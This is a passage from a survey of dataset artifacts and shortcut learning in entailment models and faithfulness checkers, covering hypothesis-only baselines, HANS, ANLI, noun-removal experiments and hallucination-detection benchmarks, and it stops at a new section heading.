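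## When the label can be guessed without reading the source

Evidence that support labels can be predicted from cues goes back to 2018, when several research groups ran the same experiment on entailment data. They deleted every premise and trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether a text entails "a woman is sleeping" depends on the text, so without it the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. On the two largest datasets, it did much better.

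### How the hypotheses gave the labels away

The label can be guessed because of how people wrote the data. For SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote three sentences about it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. MNLI used the same procedure with premises from many genres. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs in the wording that workers relied on a few quick methods. To write an entailed sentence, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal" or an exact number to "at least" or "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail, often a reason or a purpose. For a contradiction, they added a negation or gave the person an incompatible activity, such as sleeping.

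One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence was that there were at least three people on the dock, the neutral one that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction that she was not taking money for any of them. The instructions probably encouraged writers to use general terms in entailed sentences and add a purpose in neutral ones. For a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one. Sentence length also helped predict the label. The median neutral sentence in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

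The problem is that "not" appears far more often under one label than under the others. This doesn't make any label wrong, since the sentence about not taking money does contradict its caption.

A small invented dataset shows how much a single word can reveal. It has 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label, and fifty of them contain "not":

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
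| Contains "not" | 4 | 6 | 40 | 50 |
| Does not contain it | 296 | 294 | 260 | 850 |

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured such cues with the conditional probability of a label l given a word w:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Here the probability of a contradiction is 40/50, or 80%, when "not" appears, and 300/900, or 33%, when it doesn't. For a faithfulness checker, which merges neutral and contradiction into "unsupported", the word raises the probability of that verdict from 67% to 92%.

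But a program that used only this cue would gain little, because "not" is too rare. If it guessed "contradiction" whenever it found "not" and "entailment" otherwise, it would get 40 + 296 of the 900 right, or 37%, compared with 33% for always guessing the same label. A program needs many such words to reach high accuracy without the premise, and SNLI has them. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, 93% of those with "tall" were neutral and 90% of those with "instrument" were entailed.

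Deleting the examples that contain the cue doesn't solve the problem either. Removing the forty contradictions that contain "not" from the invented dataset would leave the word only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so its presence would rule out a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues raised this objection to filtering and suggested balancing the cues across labels instead.

### Accuracy without the premise

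Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI, it labelled 53.9% correctly for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for new genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

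Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a neural entailment model, removed the half that processes the premise, and trained the rest on ten datasets. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. People wrote hypotheses specifically for the "elicited" datasets, while for the "judged" ones they only labelled hypotheses from other sources. The "recast" datasets were converted automatically from data made for other tasks.

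| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | Elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

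The classifier beat guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The two elicited datasets are among the three with the largest gains, and one of them, MNLI, is part of SummaC's training data. On the judged datasets, the classifier did little or no better than guessing the most common label.

The cues were of different kinds. FN+ was made by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and a bad swap often produces an ungrammatical sentence such as "That is the way the system creations". In the researchers' sample, 88% of the sentences that the classifier correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed. SPR covers properties of the people and things in a sentence, so the classifier could use ordinary knowledge to correctly accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues regard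 this as a separate category of bias, since the regularity is a fact about the world and would remain however people wrote the hypotheses. For faithfulness checking it is no more acceptable than a give-away word, because the verdict still doesn't depend on the source.

### Whether models use the cues

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier can prove that a dataset contains cues to the label, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on both texts relies on them. The hypothesis-only classifier has to use the cues because it never sees the source, while the other model could use the source instead.

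Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. They then tested three entailment models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But easy examples may also involve easier inferences, such as recognizing that a dog is an animal, so artifacts may not explain the whole gap. DIIN must also have drawn on the premise, because it got most of the hard examples right, and a model that reproduced the hypothesis-only classifier's labels would have got them all wrong.

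Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, explain the objection with a thought experiment. A person who gets training examples that allow cheating, but not the information needed to do the task honestly, will have to cheat. The same person might learn the task properly if given all the information.

Researchers edited premises to test whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with the premise and 70% without. They then picked examples whose label a simpler model could get from surface cues, and rewrote only the premise so that a different label became correct. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone will keep its old answer and get the edited example wrong. In one original pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which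 contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. The edited premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

On the 300 edited SNLI examples, fifty for each of the six possible changes of label, RoBERTa averaged 73%. A model that only looked at word sequences got 16%, so RoBERTa plainly took the premise into account. Its accuracy was still 18 points below normal, however, and it did much worse on edits that changed the label from neutral to entailment than on the rest. It got only 42% of those right, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. In these cases, the premise supports a hypothesis that is worded like an unsupported one. A checker with the same weakness would wrongly flag supported claims that include a purpose or a colourful detail.

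Editing by hand limits how many examples a study can cover. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the editing by replacing each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, which the researchers confirmed by hand for fifty pairs from each dataset. They measured how often a model's answer changed after the swap, using only examples it had first labelled "entailment" or "contradiction". Across ten datasets for entailment and other two-part tasks, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Some datasets had strong cues that models did not use. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but less sensitive to the swap. Adding swapped pairs to the training data made models more sensitive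 in many cases.

The random swap directly tests whether a verdict depends on the source at all, but it is easy to pass. A random premise shares hardly any words with the hypothesis, so a model could pass by detecting the lack of overlap.

### Entailment with the nouns removed

Most of these experiments used models fine-tuned on the dataset being tested, so the models could learn its quirks. An LLM judge usually gets no such training. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models alongside fine-tuned models to see whether the LLMs behave differently (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*).

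Their main method was to delete every noun from both texts. "The library did not close for repairs" becomes "The did not close for", which leaves a reader with little to judge but preserves the "not". They then computed what share of its above-chance accuracy a system kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so R is (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or 72%. For models that report a score for each possible answer, the researchers first corrected for a tendency to give almost every item the same answer when the input is garbled. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. Its R was 49% after the correction and would have been 22% on raw accuracy.

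They compared MNLI with ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote specifically to fool existing models. A selection of the results:

| System | MNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72% | 56.1 | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70% | 61.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63% | 75.2 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56% | 71.4 | 26% |
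| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36% | 63.6 | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 43% | 77.9 | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, and model size made little difference. By contrast, Grok 4.7 kept nearly equal shares on the two datasets, but this result comes from one reasoning model tested on 400 items per dataset, without the correction for answer habits.

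The contrast shows that models can still solve many MNLI items after the words a person would need are removed. The models might be picking up cues such as negation, or they might have seen MNLI during training and recognise its items even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in OLMo's public training data. Premises from ANLI's first round appeared there more often than MNLI's (72% against 21%), which is the reverse of what memorisation would predict. Items with a premise in the training data also held up no better than the others.

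For a cleaner test, the researchers made new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples, the other avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended ones. That left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 that avoided known cues, plus 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

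With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). Memorisation can't explain this, since none of the models had seen either set. Nor do the MNLI-style items seem simply sturdier, because the order reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "never" and other function words. All seven models tested this way then kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). Deleting the words that carry the cues reduced performance more on the items that had contained those cues.

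With nothing deleted, the eight models scored 93–98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw these inferences without the usual cues. This rules out the strongest sceptical view, that they have learned only the cues. The scores don't show what the models do with an intact MNLI item, where the cue and the inference lead to the same answer. The items were also easy. Discarding those on which a volunteer disagreed removed difficult cases along with bad ones, and most of the remaining items had a single annotator.

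The results on MNLI itself vary more by model. When nouns were removed, the OLMo and Qwen models lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. The models that the researchers accessed through commercial services showed no such advantage, and GPT-4o lost more accuracy on the solvable items. These models could exploit cues in the new items, so it is unclear why they didn't appear to do so on MNLI.

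A model can also answer without the source because its training covered the subject. The researchers tested five models on the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Without any evidence, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, even though the wording of the questions gave a simple classifier no advantage on recent test sets. A high score without the source therefore doesn't always mean that a dataset's hypotheses are badly written.

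### Cues in text that models write

Language models now write much of the data that crowd workers used to write, including most of the synthetic examples used to train MiniCheck. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's premises. A BERT classifier trained on hypotheses alone reached 72% accuracy on the human-written set, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

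Model-written hypotheses showed the same patterns as human-written ones, but more strongly. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying its subjects were swimming, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human-written ones. GPT-4 also had the highest share of correct labels in a manual check, 94%, so checking labels one at a time wouldn't have exposed the problem.

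Developers can use paired documents in training data, as MiniCheck does, to help keep a checker from learning to guess labels from the claims alone. This is a good defence because if every claim occurs equally often under both labels, p(l | w), the probability of label l given word w, is the same for every word in the claims. The documents could still contain a cue, for instance if deleting a sentence leaves a noticeable gap.

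A related problem arises when language models write both the training data and the test. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a neighbouring field, the search for mathematics problems that are the same but worded differently. They trained one small model on pairs written with the benchmark's own published prompt, and another on pairs verified by computer algebra. The first model led by 45 percentage points on the benchmark's easiest level. On real duplicates, which were the same competition problems printed in two languages, it led by under ten points, and both models did worse than before training. Different language models had written the training pairs and the benchmark, so a shared procedure was enough to produce the larger lead. If something similar holds for faithfulness, a checker trained on synthetic errors will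 look better on a benchmark of synthetic errors than on the errors that models make unprompted.

### Hallucination benchmarks

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is one such synthetic benchmark. Its question-answering part takes questions and correct answers from an existing dataset and adds a plausible wrong answer to each question, written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote none of the correct answers, so the label depends only on who wrote the answer. The prompt also allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, so length may be another cue. In the basic test, which gives a model a question and an answer but no source, ChatGPT classified 62.6% of answers correctly. Supplying relevant facts raised this to 76.8%.

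Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that artifacts account for much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. Most of the methods are probes or other measures of a model's hidden states, and none are checkers like MiniCheck or AlignScore. As a control, they added a text-similarity score that has no access to hidden states. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, matching or beating nearly all the detectors.

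The 0.98 measures something different from the hypothesis-only result. The control compares the wording of the hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer. Because a correct answer matches itself perfectly and a wrong one doesn't, a score near 1 is almost inevitable. No detector in use has the reference answer, so the 0.98 doesn't establish that anyone could spot HaluEval's wrong answers from their wording alone.

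Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify the control by stating that HaluEval and three other benchmarks put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. This isn't accurate for HaluEval, whose standard test picks one of the two answers at random and asks for a verdict on it. A separate variant adds the correct answer for contrast, but ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 49.2% on it, so the extra answer didn't help. If the *PARALLAX* experiments did put both answers in the prompt, the leak comes from their own set-up. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's more relevant finding is that DRIFT, a probe they designed, scored 0.96 on HaluEval as they presented it and 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. Most of the other detectors stayed near chance even on the version where DRIFT scored 0.96, so they didn't use the leak. The entailment research also showed that a cue can be available without being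 used.

The other main result concerns RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported passages in answers and summaries that six language models wrote from given sources. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which would make hidden states almost useless for judging support. But their results table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78, and 0.78 would be respectable.

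Five months later, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark, also with probes. The method runs a model on the source, the question and the finished response, then averages the model's hidden states over the words of the response at a layer near the middle. A linear classifier turns this average into a probability that the response contains something unsupported.

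The amount of data probably explains most of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, about 400 for training and 100 for testing. DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each response, so with 400 examples it can fit the training set perfectly without learning anything that generalises. With only 100 test responses, a detector with no information could also score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62 by chance. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700. They also reduced each average to 512 numbers before fitting the classifier. With neither that step nor stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, their probes scored only 0.786 to 0.851 even with all the data. Several of the methods in *PARALLAX* use no labels, so their low scores may be real, but the results for its trained probes are weak evidence of what such probes can do.

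Longer responses have more room for errors, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gives an AUC of 0.664. The larger MiniCheck-Flan-T5 model did no better on the same responses, scoring 0.663. But the comparison put MiniCheck at a disadvantage, because it gave one judgment on each whole response and its developers built it for single sentences. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the AUC of their best probe dropped from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success.

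The writer's identity is another cue. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its RAGTruth responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a detector that flagged every response in Mistral's style would be right more often than not. When scored separately on each of the six writers, so that knowing the writer was no help, the best probe averaged 0.857, a drop of less than four points. Both controls suggest that the probe responds to more than these two cues, though the researchers acknowledge that other correlates remain untested and that the training and test data share one annotation convention. Removing the sources, or swapping them at random as Elazar and colleagues did, would show directly how much of the score depends on them.

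A classifier trained on claims alone would be an equally useful control for LLM-AggreFact. It may do worse there than on SNLI, for two reasons. People labelled claims that models had already written, and in the five judged datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, a classifier given only the hypothesis gained at most 6.5 points. Averaging balanced accuracy over the component datasets also removes any benefit from recognising which dataset a claim comes from. Within each dataset, however, weaker models write more unsupported claims than stronger ones, and longer claims contain more that can be wrong. A checker can use both patterns to improve its score without comparing claims with their sources.

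## Word overlap and the adversarial entailment tests

A program can also guess support labels by counting how many of the claim's words occur in the source. For example, the source "The library closed in March 2019 for roof repairs and reopened in June 2020" supports the claim "The building was shut for over a year" but contains only two of its eight words. The same source contradicts "The library reopened in March 2019" but contains all six of its words. Word counting can still score well on a test with few such cases. Neither a hypothesis-only classifier nor swapping in a random source can reveal the problem, because the counting program compares both texts.

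Removing the cues in the hypotheses may still leave word overlap as a cue. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) ranked the three SNLI hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and labelled the closest one entailed and the most distant one a contradiction. This crude method did better on SNLI's "hard" examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, than on the easy ones.

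### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the objects, so it had learned location instead of shape.

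They sort decision rules by which pictures each rule works on. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails even on the training pictures. An overfitted rule works on those but not on new pictures of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails when the layout changes, while the intended rule still works. So a test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule, however large it is.

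An artifact is a property of a dataset, unlike a shortcut, which is a property of a trained model. Geirhos and colleagues call the regularity in the data a shortcut opportunity. It can occur even in a carefully built dataset, because cows usually stand on grass and a faithful summary of an article about a library will usually contain the word "library".

Not every failure on a hard test involves a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut would get ordinary items right and err in a predictable direction on items designed to expose the shortcut. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested whether entailment models recognize that "caused the car to stop" suggests an unusual way of stopping it. DeBERTa scored 0% on 188 pairs because it always answered "neutral", which was never the official answer. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested small language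 models on a controlled entailment task and found that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same label to nearly all of 42,000 prompts. A model that always gives one answer may not understand the task at all, or may simply be biased toward that answer.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test around that prediction. They called it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three rules for deciding that a premise entails a hypothesis, each a special case of the one before:

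| Rule: answer "entailed" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails | MNLI training pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
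| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

When every word of an MNLI hypothesis occurs in its premise, the overlap rule is right 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and add a second one for negation. The exceptions also make up less than 0.1% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. If they are as rare in the test set, a model could get all of them wrong without noticeably lowering its score.

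McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. The dancing actor example comes from the template "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", with the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least fifty times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

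They then tested four models trained on MNLI. HANS has only two labels, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed".

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
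| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Averaged over the three rules, BERT labeled 97% of the entailed pairs and 88% of the non-entailed pairs as entailed, which gives a Youden's index of only 0.09. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every pair wrong.

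All HANS hypotheses consist of words from the premise, so a model that follows the overlap rule and a model that always answers "entailed" get identical scores. Only the MNLI column rules out a model that always answers "entailed", since such a model would score about a third there. HANS also cannot show whether a model wrongly rejects entailed hypotheses that use new words.

### Tests written against a model

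*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses were written by people instead of generated from templates. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a particular model would mislabel. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model made a mistake, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Only confirmed mistakes went into the test set, while the training set also included hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly.

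The first round tested a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds tested groups of RoBERTa models whose training data also included the items from earlier rounds. Confirmed mistakes fell from 18% of the collected examples in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third. In one second-round item, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat, and the model labeled it "entailed". Almost every content word of the hypothesis is in the passage, so the mistake is consistent with an overlap rule, but one item can't establish that the model used one.

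After training on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on them in 2019. A version trained on the hypotheses alone scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues describe these hypothesis-only results as poor. The scores are well below the 71.4% the same version reached on SNLI, but well above the 33% expected from guessing. In the last two rounds, including the passage added less than three points.

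Such a dataset shows that people can find a model's mistakes, and roughly how much effort this takes. It doesn't identify the rule behind the mistakes, because the writers changed many things at once. The scores also depend on the opponent. The RoBERTa models used as opponents in the third round got 20.4% of that round's test items right, while a BERT model trained on nearly the same data got 33.4%. Training on ANLI didn't fix the reliance on overlap either. In another test, which lowers the overlap by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses without changing the correct labels, RoBERTa scored 67.9% without ANLI in its training data and 67.4% with it, although Nie and colleagues write that ANLI appeared particularly useful there.

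Contrast sets give more control. Researchers make them by editing an existing item as little as possible so that the correct label changes, as in the premises that Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people revise NLI pairs in a similar way and added the results to training data. If a source supports only one of the claims "The library reopened in June 2020" and "The library reopened in March 2019", a word-counting program that gives both the same score will get exactly one right, whatever its threshold. Over many such pairs, its accuracy would be 50%, but it would never get both claims in a pair right, so counting complete pairs reveals a reliance on word overlap that ordinary accuracy hides. The edits show which changes of meaning a model missed, but not how often those changes occur in real text, and the editors' own writing habits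 may affect the wording.

### What a failure shows

Some sentences in HANS, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", are unusual and hard even for people to read. McCoy and colleagues found that crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, even after the researchers had excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. People from the same pool had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, however, so the labels are sound. Difficulty alone would not explain why BERT's errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs, since the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). The rarity of such sentences is a stronger objection to HANS, because a weakness that affects one pair in a thousand matters little to someone whose texts resemble MNLI.

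A second objection is that the models had never seen such examples. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored 100%, or within a point of it, on every part of HANS. The Decomposable Attention model still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, because it has no information about word order. BERT could evidently learn to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, and other research had already shown that it could match verbs to their subjects.

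This shows that such models can learn the relation, but it doesn't rule out that BERT had learned a shortcut. One would expect even a capable model to learn a shortcut if its training data rarely distinguished the shortcut from the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data.

The repair may also have taught BERT the templates rather than the entailment relation. The researchers tested this by retraining the models five times, each time withholding six of the thirty templates for testing. Averaged over all thirty, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 97% to 73%. BERT generalized well to some templates, getting every subject–object swap right without having trained on any. But when the added data included non-entailed passives and no entailed ones, its accuracy on entailed passives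 fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, rejecting any hypothesis whose premise was in the passive.

The researchers also tested BERT on comparative sentences from another team's dataset, which have different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. With the added training data, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones, with no loss on the entailed pairs. BERT therefore learned something more general than the thirty templates, but still fell far short of recognizing entailment.

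The competing explanations predict different results, so a combination of tests can often separate them:

- If a model follows a shortcut, it does well on ordinary data, and its errors fall where the rule gives the wrong answer.
- A model that lacks the ability keeps failing after training on suitable examples.
- When training has taught only a template, accuracy rises on that template and stays put, or falls, on constructions left out of training.

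A HANS score on its own can mislead in either direction. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe ChatGLM3-6B, a small language model, as the one most affected by shortcuts. With three worked examples in its prompt, it got every entailed HANS pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong. But it scored only 35.6% on a sample of MNLI with equal numbers of each label, about what a model would get by answering "entailment" every time. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence. Its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. They traced both changes to the summaries, which exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model more likely to answer "not entailed".

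The practical evidence is still behavioural, and even a well-designed set of tests leaves it uncertain how a model reaches its answers, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that examining a model's internal computations could reveal entailment shortcuts without hand-built test sets. They concede that current methods often fail, because an internal feature that seems to cause a behaviour in one kind of text may do something else in another.

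### Scores since 2024

The HANS figures below average the three rules equally where the researchers reported them separately.

| Model and year of the report | Preparation | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Gemini-Pro (2024) | Prompt only | 76% | 83% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Prompt only | 86% | 96% | 85% | 90% |
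| GPT-4o (2025) | Prompt only | 91% | not reported | not reported | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 92% | 99.9% | 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2026) | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 93% | 99% | 45% | 72% |

The 2024 results come from Yuan and colleagues, and the GPT-4o result comes from Min and colleagues. The two 2026 rows come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

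The stronger prompted models no longer show the most striking failure of 2019. GPT-4 correctly classified 100% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, which include the subject–object swaps. It was weaker on subsequences (74%) and constituents (80%). Asking it to reason step by step raised the constituent score to 94% but lowered the subsequence score to 61%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining weakness persists in newer models.

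Models fine-tuned on MNLI still often accept non-entailed pairs as entailed when the two sentences share many words. The Llama and Qwen models make far fewer of these errors than BERT did, but they accept more than half of the non-entailed pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and reducing shortcuts, an ordinary BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still got only 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. The method raised this to 54.3% on average, with large differences between training runs.

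Because the prompted models are also larger, the table can't show that fine-tuning on MNLI causes the difference. A comparison within one model is better evidence because size stays constant. When Yuan and colleagues added three MNLI examples to GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt, its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 84% to 39%, while its accuracy on entailed ones rose from 70% to 93%. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists word overlap among the shortcuts that models can pick up from examples in a prompt. GPT-4 showed no comparable drop, and its score on non-entailed constituent pairs rose.

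ANLI remains hard for language models. In the November 2026 noun-removal study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, eight language models averaged between 51% and 78% on the intact items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning switched off, scored 57.7%, barely above the 56.1% of a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI. The same language models did well on the newly written items without cues, so their low ANLI scores don't show a general inability to draw inferences. ANLI also contains some cues, since a simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 42–43% right.

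### When the findings would apply to checkers

Entailment models and faithfulness checkers do similar work, but a weakness in one carries over to the other only if they share its cause.

Shared training data is the clearest way for a faithfulness checker to pick up the word-overlap shortcut. SummaC's default model was trained partly on MNLI, so its training rewarded reliance on overlap, as BERT's did. MiniCheck's paired documents guard against guessing from the claim alone, but they may still reward counting shared words, because deleting a sentence that a claim depends on usually also deletes some of the claim's words. The document that supports the claim will therefore tend to share more words with it. An LLM judge doesn't need this kind of training, but putting a few entailment examples in its prompt could bring the shortcut back.

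Shared architecture is a weaker reason to suspect that checkers rely on word overlap. Many checkers use models similar to BERT, but BERT learned to handle swapped subjects and objects when its training data required it. Architecture matters when it discards necessary information, as the Decomposable Attention model did with word order. QuestEval has a related limitation because it compares answers by their shared words.

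The third possibility does not require the same data or architecture. If supported claims tend to repeat the source's words and unsupported ones tend to add new words, such as "two million pounds", then overlap also predicts the label in faithfulness data. Any checker trained or selected on that data may then rely on overlap. The correlation would be weaker in text where most errors rearrange the source's words, by giving an event the wrong date or exchanging two names. Comparing supported and unsupported claims that overlap equally with their sources would show how well a checker works without this cue.

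## Tests made on the checkers themselves

In 2021 Yiran Chen, Pengfei Liu and Xipeng Qiu published a paper on whether factuality checkers are reliable. Ramprasad and Wallace count it among the early studies of how checkers respond to particular kinds of error. Later studies looked for the cues that influence checkers' scores, starting with copying.

### Copied text

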